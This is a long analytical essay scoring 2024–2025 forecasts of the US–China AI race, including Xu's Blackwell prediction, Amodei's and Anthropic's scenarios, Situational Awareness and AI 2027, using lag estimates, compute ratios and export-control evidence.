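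Beijing's instruction pushed companies towards using Nvidia chips abroad. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In the same post, quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Huang disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

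Kratsios speaks for a government that wants to show why its controls need enforcing, and his word "likely" leaves room for doubt. But other reports also suggest that Moonshot depended on such chips:

- In late July, Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported that the company wanted more of them for a model significantly larger than Kimi K3.
- In early November, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that it was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe, which US law still allowed.
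- Later that month, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could double if it lost all its overseas compute, in a report carried by The Business Times.

Alibaba also used foreign data centres. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for it in Johor, Malaysia, though The Business Times' summary of the report doesn't specify the chips' generation.

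Chinese laboratories' demand for foreign compute makes sense given what they had at home. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited several of them in April 2026, found that most trained on Nvidia chips and that Huawei's were good enough only for inference. Huxiu published his account in *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026).

Moonshot's research mattered too. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traced Kimi K3 to months of work on the model's design and training methods, which the company's chief executive had described at an Nvidia conference in March. Moonshot had found enough chips to build a strong model but not enough to meet demand after the launch, so it suspended new subscriptions.

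If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips, the model's success is evidence against the assumption that Chinese labs would have to do without them. It is little evidence against Xu's view that the chips give an advantage.

### The score in May, July and December 2026

Xu repeated the prediction in November 2024 without any condition about looser controls or foreign rentals, so its headline claim can be judged by whether the gap widened. December 2025 is the obvious baseline for a widening "in 2026". The May and July verdicts below are the ones the forecast would have received if the year had ended then.

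| Date | Lag on the ECI at the latest major Chinese release | Score gap on the ECI | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7.5 to 8.0 months | 7.7 points | | Starting point |
| May 2026 | 5.0 to 6.4 months | About 6.5 points | CAISI lag of about 8 months | Partly borne out |
| July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | About 4.5 points | Kimi K3 near the top of several rankings | Not borne out |
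| December 2026 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Best US score on GDPx about twice the best Chinese score | Still open |

The score gap for May compares Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5.5, and the one for July compares Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5.

The May assessment is the most favorable to Xu's forecast. The gap had already narrowed on the Epoch index, but CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, slightly more than Epoch AI's long-run average of seven. This comparison is weak support for Xu because the two figures come from different sets of tests.

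Other assessments that spring differed even more. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. JPMorganChase warned that Anthropic's Mythos could widen differences in cyber capability "overnight", although it expected China to develop comparable technology.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) said it could reduce the gap to weeks. The lag did not fall that far, but both it and the score gap were smaller than in December 2025. In August, the research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated each layer of the competition. It judged a group made up of the G7 and other countries dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but level with China in AI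 models. By Xu's reasoning, dominance in chips and cloud infrastructure should have produced a lead in models.

By December the evidence was less favourable to China. Its best models scored at most about half as high as OpenAI's best on GDPx, although that test was only a month old and there are no scores from the previous December to compare. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Instead it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size, The Business Times reported.

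The Epoch index score of the best Chinese model available on 31 December 2026 would settle the forecast. The lag grows by a month for every month that passes without a better Chinese model. If the best is still Kimi K3, the lag at the end of the year will be ten to eleven months, compared with about nine at the end of 2025, and Xu will have been right about the direction. If a Chinese model has matched GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored about 158, the lag will be a little over eight months and the forecast will have failed. Alibaba and Moonshot both released notable models in November, so either result is possible.

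Lambert made a similar prediction in the interview that Huxiu published in July. He estimated the American lead at about five or six months and expected the generally accepted estimate to grow to between six months and a year over the following 12 months. One reason was that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to test many new designs. The forecast period ends in July 2027.

### What Xu said later

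Xu has continued to write about the competition without publicly withdrawing the forecast. After R1's release in early 2025, he said in *DeepSeek*, an interview with the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, that export controls had "worked reasonably well" and that Chinese laboratories would have gone much further without them. He also described AI developers in general as perhaps six or nine months ahead of one another. That is a much shorter lead than the one to two years he had given for China in November, but he did not present it as a revision.

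In January 2026, *The AI Competition as a Football Game* (Xu, 2026) scored the contest as if it were an American football game at half-time. Xu put the United States ahead 29 to 25 across energy, infrastructure, chips, models and applications. China led 7 to 3 on energy, while the United States led 26 to 18 on the other four combined. The score covered the whole contest at that moment and did not predict whether the gap in models would widen.

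Xu visited most of China's leading laboratories before writing Interconnected's *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill* in June 2026. By then he was paying more attention to data. He argued that China had no developed industry selling high-quality training data, and that some independent laboratories used distillation to compensate. He thought that cutting off their access to distillation would set them back temporarily and would have little effect on laboratories inside large technology companies, which have their own data. The post did not revisit Blackwell or the 2026 forecast, and no title in Interconnected's *Archive* up to 26 June indicates a reassessment.

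## Dario Amodei and Anthropic on a world with one or two leading AI powers

Three months after Xu's forecast about a single generation of chips, Dario Amodei, the co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, made the broader claim that access to chips could decide whether the world has one leading AI power or two. In May 2026 Anthropic developed the idea into two scenarios for 2028, with leads measured in months. Most of these claims can't be judged yet. Among the 2025 claims that can, the one about Chinese chipmaking has held up better than those about models and smuggling.

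### The January 2025 forecast

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025 (Willison 2025), just after DeepSeek released its R1 model and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. He thought R1 made export controls more important, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, had given a similar date that month in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal.

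Amodei was sure that several American companies would have the chips. What happened next would depend on China:

- If China also got millions of chips, both countries would have very powerful AI. He called this a bipolar world and doubted that it would stay balanced, because China might put more talent and money into military uses and pull ahead.
- If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. In this unipolar world, they might take a long-lasting lead.

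Only well-enforced export controls, he wrote, could keep China from getting the chips.

Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less to train. The lower cost did not surprise him, because he guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold each year. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, perhaps a third to a half of what a major American company had, so it had not succeeded without large numbers of chips.

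The same trend makes the distinction between his two worlds less clear. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, a country short of chips still reaches that ability, but later. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China. With a ninth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, a follower would be about 19 months behind, because the compute needed falls about ninefold in 1.6 years (4^1.6 ≈ 9). If the follower's compute also doubled every year, the delay would be about 13 months. A chip shortage therefore gives the leader extra time, and whether a unipolar world lasts depends on what the leader can do in that time.

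### How a lead could feed on itself

Amodei said it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last, but that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to build smarter ones.

Faster research does not by itself make the lag grow. If the follower speeds up just as much when it reaches the same level, the score gap widens but the lag stays the same. The lag grows only if the follower moves through the same stages more slowly than the leader did.

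An advantage in chips could widen a lead in AI. When AI does much of the research, a laboratory with more chips can run more copies of its model as researchers. Suppose the next stage takes the leader six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A follower with a ninth of the compute works at a third of the speed and needs 18 months. If it starts the stage six months behind, it finishes 18 months behind. If speed rises only with the fourth root of compute, it finishes about ten months behind. Nobody knows the right exponent, and much of the disagreement over lasting leads is about its value.

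Parrack also expects a compute advantage to increasingly speed up research as AI improves. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If three American companies split the ninefold advantage equally, each would have only three times as much compute as a pooled Chinese project.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He was well placed to notice because he runs a company where this was happening, but the essay's opening gives his judgement and no measurements. If he was right, the process that could widen a lead has started.

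Evidence on whether the lead is growing is mixed. On the Epoch index, China's lag shrank from about eight months in December 2025 to about five in July 2026, when the speed-up was only beginning. In November the best American model scored about twice as high as the best Chinese model on GDPx. A self-reinforcing lead would produce a gap like that at first, but so would almost any hard new test before followers have trained for it. Google has plenty of chips but also did poorly on the test, which suggests that chips alone are not enough.

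A follower can also use the leader's models to narrow the gap. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese laboratories distil American models and use them as tools in their own AI research. As long as American companies sell their best models, followers get some of the same research help as the leader. The effect Amodei described should therefore be strongest if laboratories keep their best models to themselves.

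### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its scenarios on 14 May 2026. It expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and asked how far ahead the United States would be at that point.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Access to American chips | Washington closes gaps in the controls and pays for enforcement | Smuggling and overseas data centres continue, and Washington loosens controls |
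| Distillation | The government and laboratories disrupt it | It continues |
| Chinese AI companies abroad | Confined to a small group of autocracies | A large and growing share of the market, especially in poorer countries |

In scenario one, China would not match a major 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. The description of scenario two is less consistent, because Anthropic's introduction describes Chinese companies as catching up and "even overtaking America", while the scenario itself leaves them slightly behind. The scenario itself is the longer version and the better one to score.

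Scenario two requires almost no change in the gap. Anthropic said the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", and the scenario's lead of a few months in 2028 would be about the same or slightly smaller. Scenario one would roughly double or quadruple the lag measured in summer 2026. Anthropic wrote only that such a lead "may be possible" if governments acted.

Anthropic credited Chinese laboratories with world-class talent but thought they had stayed close through two workarounds. The first was access to American chips, either smuggled into China or used in data centres abroad, and the second was distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. On chips, Anthropic cited a criminal case over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

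At a conference on 15 July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that the US led by an average of six to nine months and said the lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The next day, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which lagged by about five months.

Chhabra's higher range is close to the 13 to 19 months that a ninefold compute advantage implies on Amodei's cost trend. This makes scenario one somewhat plausible, but all the inputs are rough. If overseas chips had already made the effective ratio much smaller than nine, there is also little left for distillation to explain.

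### What changed between the two texts

The 2025 forecast allowed for roughly two outcomes, in which China either had very powerful AI in 2026–2027 or was shut out for a time. By 2026, even Anthropic's preferred outcome had China getting there one or two years after the US. That lead is shorter than the three years Amodei used to illustrate the stakes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, when he wrote that a country that far behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

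The list of things to control also grew. In 2025 Amodei took no position on reports of distillation and wrote about chips smuggled in or bought before a ban. Sixteen months later, distillation and remote access to foreign data centres were central to Anthropic's explanation. This makes scenario one harder to reach, because Washington has to close several routes at once.

Anthropic was, however, more confident about a self-reinforcing lead than Amodei, who had called it a "possibility". It stated that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. The evidence for this was weaker than Anthropic's wording. The lag on the Epoch index was longer in spring 2026 than when R1 came out, but it had been shrinking since December 2025.

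In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive in as little as one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). In June, he called it likely if the scaling laws, which link more computing power to better models, held for "a year or two longer". That moves the end of his range from December 2027 to about mid-2028.

### The lead as a limit on slowing down

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it essentially impossible to slow AI development, because autocracies would carry on. On 12 September he called for a slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises him as arguing that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, the lead determines how much time is available for safety work.

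Chhabra estimated in July that the US lead was six to nine months. Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By that estimate, the United States could not slow down for even one year without losing its lead, so it would need either a lead like the one in scenario one or China's agreement to slow down as well.

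Amodei urged Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and made global coordination the last step of his plan. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he again called for both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

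The measured lag may not show how long American companies could slow down before China caught up, though. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in a LessWrong forum post that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown abilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and the use of American models. If the derived part is large, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than six to nine months. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, the lead would shrink by close to a month for every month of the slowdown.

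### Objections, and Anthropic's commercial interest

After the September essay, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". In the American press, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

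Amodei wrote in 2025 that export controls were not a way to "duck the competition", since American companies would still need better models. Anthropic has also given up some sales. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the company had barred Chinese-owned firms from its models, although the ban also protects it from distillation.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to compare its figures with other people's. Its estimate of six to nine months agrees well with Epoch AI's average of seven and CAISI's six to eight. Chhabra's estimate of 12 to 18 months without distillation is much harder to check, because it describes something that didn't happen.

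Other critics doubt that controls produce a lead at all. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were learning to use compute more efficiently because it was scarce, and that this scarcity might be speeding up their progress. Amodei replied in effect that DeepSeek had not been especially short of chips. Anthropic later added that laboratories find efficient methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Kimi K3 does not settle the argument, because Moonshot worked on its methods for months and, according to the White House, also used banned chips.

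CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises the objection that strict controls could also encourage China to develop its own chips. Anthropic answers that Beijing started its largest chip programmes years before the controls. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The evidence so far favours Anthropic, but strict controls could still backfire in this way after 2028.

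Bauschard questions what the United States would be leading in, since China could have slightly weaker models and still use AI in more factories, vehicles and government offices. Anthropic accepts much of this, and wrote that faster adoption could more than make up for weaker models.

Critics also question whether a large lead would be stable. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter Beijing and make cooperation on safety easier. Bauschard warns that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or the American AI effort if they thought they would soon lose the chance. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second. If Salib is right, the lead Anthropic wants would make the third step of Amodei's plan harder.

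### Scoring the 2025 claims

| Claim from January 2025 | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026–2027 | In June Amodei still placed it a year or two away | Still open |
| Several US companies will have millions of chips in 2026–2027 | Company chip counts at the end of 2027 would decide it | Still open |
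| China will have such AI in that period only if it gets millions of chips | Depends on the arrival of such AI and on Chinese access to chips, including abroad | Still open |
| DeepSeek's shortfall in chips against US companies will grow greatly | National estimates point that way; a ratio well above 3 between companies would confirm it | Still open |
| Several companies can make good reasoning models only temporarily | R1's very short lag did not last, but more Chinese companies now make strong models | Partly borne out |
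| Chinese chips will not compete with American ones any time soon | Huawei is far behind Nvidia in output, and its chips are used mainly for inference | Borne out |
| It is hard to hide $10 billion of smuggling | Large-scale smuggling came to light, but only after many chips had arrived | Partly borne out |

On reasoning models, Amodei was right that R1 had appeared at an unusually favourable moment. R1 was one to four months behind the frontier, and the lag grew to about eight months by the end of 2025. But he also expected fewer companies to be able to compete over time. In a ChinaTalk interview soon after the essay, he counted one Chinese company near the frontier. By mid-2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released models within about eight months of the frontier.

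Amodei valued DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the $10 billion limit in his smuggling claim would buy 500,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips implies a trade worth several billion dollars, perhaps close to that limit. Renting chips abroad, by contrast, was legal and did not need to be hidden.

### What would tell the scenarios apart by 2028

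The lag on the Epoch index or in CAISI's tests is the most direct evidence. A lag of at least 12 months that grows during 2028 would fit scenario one, and a lag of six months or less would fit scenario two. A lag between six and 12 months would fit neither. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, which is within that range.

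The test has to include policy because Anthropic made a claim about causes. The rule of 19 November 2026 on overseas data centres closes one of the gaps Anthropic named. If the lag is still about six months in 2028 even though Washington has enforced the rule, smuggling has fallen and laboratories have blocked most distillation, Anthropic will have underestimated what Chinese laboratories can do on their own. If the lag passes 12 months while those gaps stay open, the lead will have grown for some other reason, possibly the self-reinforcing effect.

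In scenario one, Chinese companies also have few customers outside friendly autocracies. But in October 2026 a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, which is much closer to scenario two.

A voluntary slowdown would make these forecasts harder to score. If American companies pace themselves as Amodei proposes, the lag could shrink even if the controls work as Anthropic hopes. If they hold back their strongest models, the lag measured from public releases will understate the real one. Scoring the forecasts fairly in 2028 will therefore require knowing when American laboratories finished training their models, as well as when they released them.

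## Two scenario forecasts: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Amodei expected chip supply to decide how far behind China would be. Seven months before his essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that secrecy would matter more. He predicted that American laboratories would discover methods that could put them years ahead and then let China steal them. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) started from the view that methods leak anyway and compute decides who leads.

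AI 2027 predicted that China would be about six months behind in mid-2026, which was nearly right. It also predicted that Beijing would start merging the country's AI research and pooling its chips that summer, but no evidence of this has emerged. This matters because the pooling was supposed to keep the lag small.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast: years of lead, if the secrets hold

Aschenbrenner used "algorithmic secrets" to mean unpublished methods that let a laboratory get more ability out of the same chips. He argued in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* that the coming breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. He thought they were working out how to train models once training text ran short, and that China would be stuck without those methods.

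*Situational Awareness* estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. Having American secrets could be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much compute, which is two to four years of progress at that rate.

But Aschenbrenner wrote that the laboratories' security was so poor that they would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, that is, by June 2026. Unless they tightened security very soon, he expected China to take the methods and match American models.

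Leopold Aschenbrenner gave chips less weight than most forecasters did. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he called Chinese models at best equal to those from second-tier American laboratories, but thought China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its methods. Chinese chipmakers could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which he considered good enough. A Huawei chip comparable to the A100 cost about $17,000. Nvidia's H100 was about three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so the same computing power cost China two to two and a half times as much.

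By his figures, even a threefold rise in manufacturing costs would make a Chinese data centre only less than a quarter more expensive, because manufacturing made up less than a fifth of an Nvidia chip's price and chips were 50 to 60% of a data centre's cost. He expected electric power to limit the largest clusters, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

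This argument is about price, but Huawei's small estimated output compared with Nvidia's suggests that China's harder problem was making enough chips. Aschenbrenner himself called the number of chips China could make a "critical open question".

### How the essay's China claims have fared

In mid-2026 China was roughly five to eight months behind the US. Aschenbrenner expected the US to lead by years if security was good and China to catch up if it wasn't, so the actual gap falls between his two forecasts. His forecast that China would match American models was for when AI becomes as capable as human researchers, which hasn't happened yet, so it can't be judged.

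The claim about leaked secrets is too vague to score, because someone can pass on a training method in an hour's conversation and leave no public trace. Linwei Ding's conviction in January 2026 for stealing Google's chip secrets does little to test it, because Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023 and Aschenbrenner had already cited the arrest as a warning.

He also expected "far more divergence" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models over the next couple of years. His forecast about open models did not come true. Epoch AI found that they were an average of four months behind closed ones in 2026. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* had made the same objection earlier, when the estimated gap was still about a year.

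The gap between countries also shrank. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. He expected American labs to be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". If the secrets did leak, his forecast of divergence arguably never applied to China. Nobody can rule that out without knowing what leaked, but leaks can't explain all of China's progress, because DeepSeek also developed important design improvements of its own.

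Harris (2026) published a broader scorecard, *How did Leopold do?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum almost two years after the essay. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it twice. The scorecard rated most of the essay's specific claims about China as correct, including those on 7-nanometre chips, power and espionage. It counted two misses, because Chinese laboratories had innovated independently and open models had thrived at the frontier.

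Aschenbrenner's two misses matter more than their number because they weaken his policy argument. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, guarding the original delays a rival by only months, whereas he hoped for a lead of about two years. One commenter on the post, who runs a separate scorecard, graded the open-model claim wrong. Another, huw, suggested that distillation might be cheaper and easier for China than theft.

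### AI 2027: methods leak, so compute decides

The AI Futures Project also thought American secrets were leaking, but in every direction, because companies learn from each other's papers, hire each other's researchers and study each other's models. Aschenbrenner believed that vetting a few dozen key people at each laboratory could stop most leaks. The AI Futures Project thought that very strict security would drive researchers away, and expected leaks to continue into 2027 and 2028. If rivals soon share the same methods, they will differ only in how much compute they have.

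*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research. A new development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant houses DeepCent's huge data centre, and a group led by DeepCent soon has almost half of China's compute and more than 80% of the country's new chips. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights, or parameters, of OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2.

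AI 2027 describes its scenario as a best guess and says the part up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than what follows, so it is fair to score the events of 2026 separately. The scenario is still one path among many, and not every detail can be expected to come true.

### How a fivefold advantage becomes a lag of months

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The group expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production.

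AI 2027 supported the forecast with spending figures. American companies were spending about four times as much on AI chips as Chinese companies in 2025, and sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. At those rates, American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute, so their fivefold lead in total chips would slowly grow. The AI Futures Project considered the two ratios close enough to call the gap steady.

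Each country's chips are divided among many owners, so a fivefold national lead doesn't give any one American company five times the compute of its Chinese rival. AI 2027 assumed that China would start concentrating its compute in 2026 and would put two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into one project. American compute would stay scattered, with the leading company holding 15 to 20% of the world total. That company would then have only one and a half to two times as much compute as China's project.

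The forecast was a lag of three to six months through 2028. *Why America Wins* doesn't give a formula for converting the ratio into months, but Amodei's guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year provides one. The last column below assumes that both sides' methods are equally good and that the follower's compute doesn't grow.

| What is compared | US share of world compute | Chinese share | Ratio | Implied lag |
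|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries | 75% | 15% | 5 | 14 months |
| Largest projects, with Chinese pooling | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 | 3.5–6 months |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek in 2025 | 5–10% | about 1% | 5–10 | 14–20 months |

Pooling greatly shortens the estimated lag. With pooling, this rough method gives almost exactly the lag that the AI Futures Project predicted, but without it the lag is more than a year. If the follower's compute also doubled every year, the unpooled lag would still be about nine to 13 months.

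The scenario's timetable for pooling compute was tight. If the project starts with half of China's compute and receives 80% of new chips, China's total must grow 2.25-fold before the project holds two-thirds of it. If the total doubled every year, that would take 14 months, until about September 2027.

In the US, who owns AI compute differs a good deal from who uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's compute at the end of 2025, or 12 to 15% of the world total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. The two companies with the strongest models in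 late 2026 therefore had much less compute at the end of 2025 than Google owned.

This supports the claim that American compute would be scattered, but a single company could still reach 15 to 20% in 2026 or 2027. Counting the chips each company owns would not show whether one has, because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, and Google rents many of its own to other firms.

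### Could talent or Chinese chips make up the difference?

Some readers objected that China's large supply of researchers could offset a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project doubted that China had a lead in talent, because American laboratories recruit from all over the world. It also argued that extra researchers add little when compute for experiments is short. In its model, having 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, made progress only 25 times faster. It concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times would make hardly any difference.

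That conclusion is too strong for the numbers given. If research speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase implies an exponent of about 0.47. Four times as many researchers would then nearly double the speed. That could take months off a lag, though it would not cancel a tenfold shortage of chips. The group's other argument, that China probably has no such advantage, is more persuasive.

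The group expected China's chipmaker SMIC to stay behind through 2027 and 2028. It thought China might make significant numbers of chips domestically in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if Washington firmly enforced its export controls and extended them to key equipment and components. The group accepted that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI came only in the 2030s, so its confidence in an American lead depended on fast AI progress.

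### Did China pool its compute?

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had concluded that the Party had not merged China's AI projects and made compute a top priority. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the mid-2026 section of *AI 2027* "more of a miss" than the one before it. They noted that they are not China experts, but would probably have heard if the Party had made these changes.

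Moonshot's search for Nvidia chips in Europe also suggests that China has not pooled its chips nationally, since companies sharing a pool would have less reason to look abroad individually. Chinese customs also blocked H200 chips, which a government trying to gather every chip it can would have little reason to do. JoshYou, another commenter on Harris's post, read the blocking as a sign that Beijing cared more about building up Huawei than about reaching human-level AI quickly.

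Beijing may have a different goal. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a similar strategy, sometimes called "fast follow", in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He wrote that China would accept being somewhat behind in compute, and therefore in models, for about ten years while it built up its chip industry, and would try to limit the gap to one or two years through smuggling and theft. That lag is longer than *AI 2027* predicted, and the strategy needs no crash programme.

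Claude's evaluation for Harris counted "CCP waking up" among Aschenbrenner's correct predictions, while Kokotajlo's group wrote that "China Wakes Up" had not yet happened. The two judgements are compatible if the first refers to greater political attention and the second to nationalisation. But Aschenbrenner said to plan for a full national effort by China, and there is little sign of one.

A secret project remains possible. But the scenario's zone would have enough power for the world's largest cluster, take most of China's new chips and eventually house the best researchers on site. It would be hard to hide the chips while the companies that lost them were still releasing new models.

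AI progress has been slower than the scenario predicted, which is a partial excuse. According to the August update, events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% speed, counting from April 2025, a step due in July 2026 would happen in December 2026. That later date is almost here, and the scenario gave a specific date anyway.

### The score, part by part

| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
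|---|---|---|
| China about six months behind in mid-2026 | Five to six months on the ECI, six to eight in CAISI's tests | Borne out |
| Lag of three to six months through 2028 | Within the range on the ECI in July 2026 | Still open |
| Chip shares of about 75% and 15% through 2027 | Broadly consistent so far | Still open |
| China begins to pool its AI companies and compute in mid-2026 | No sign of a merger or a national cluster | Not borne out |
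| Other US companies three to nine months behind the leader in late 2025 | Zero to two months | Not borne out |
| Leading US laboratory reaches security level 3 by mid-2026 | AI Futures Project judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not | Not borne out |

The August update called six months "basically right". It cited an estimate of about four months on the ECI, but the three forecasters suspected that the true gap was larger. If China were only four months behind, it should by then have had a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, but the forecasters saw none.

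That success did not depend on pooling, because DeepCent is already six months behind when the scenario's Chinese government steps in, but the forecast through 2028 does. *Why America Wins* cites Chinese concentration to explain why a fivefold advantage would produce "only" a short lag. Yet the Chinese companies stayed separate and remained closer to their US rivals than their compute would suggest.

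Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu (now Z.ai) and its rival MiniMax combined. By the rough conversion used above, a tenfold difference implies a lag of about 20 months, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by only about six months in CAISI's tests. Spending is an imperfect measure of training compute, since some of it pays for serving customers. But that seems unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy, so the forecast's arithmetic probably leaves out something important.

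If China still hasn't pooled its chips and its lag grows to a year, the numerical forecast will have failed, but the reasoning about concentration will look better. If the lag stays at three to six months without pooling, the forecast will have been right about the lag but wrong about the reason for it.

Lifland and colleagues had no precise figure for China's share of chips but still found the scenario's 12% reasonable. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* put the share owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other American owners add to that, so a US share of 75% is plausible. But these shares are counted by owner, so an American company's chips in Malaysia count as American even if a Chinese laboratory rents them.

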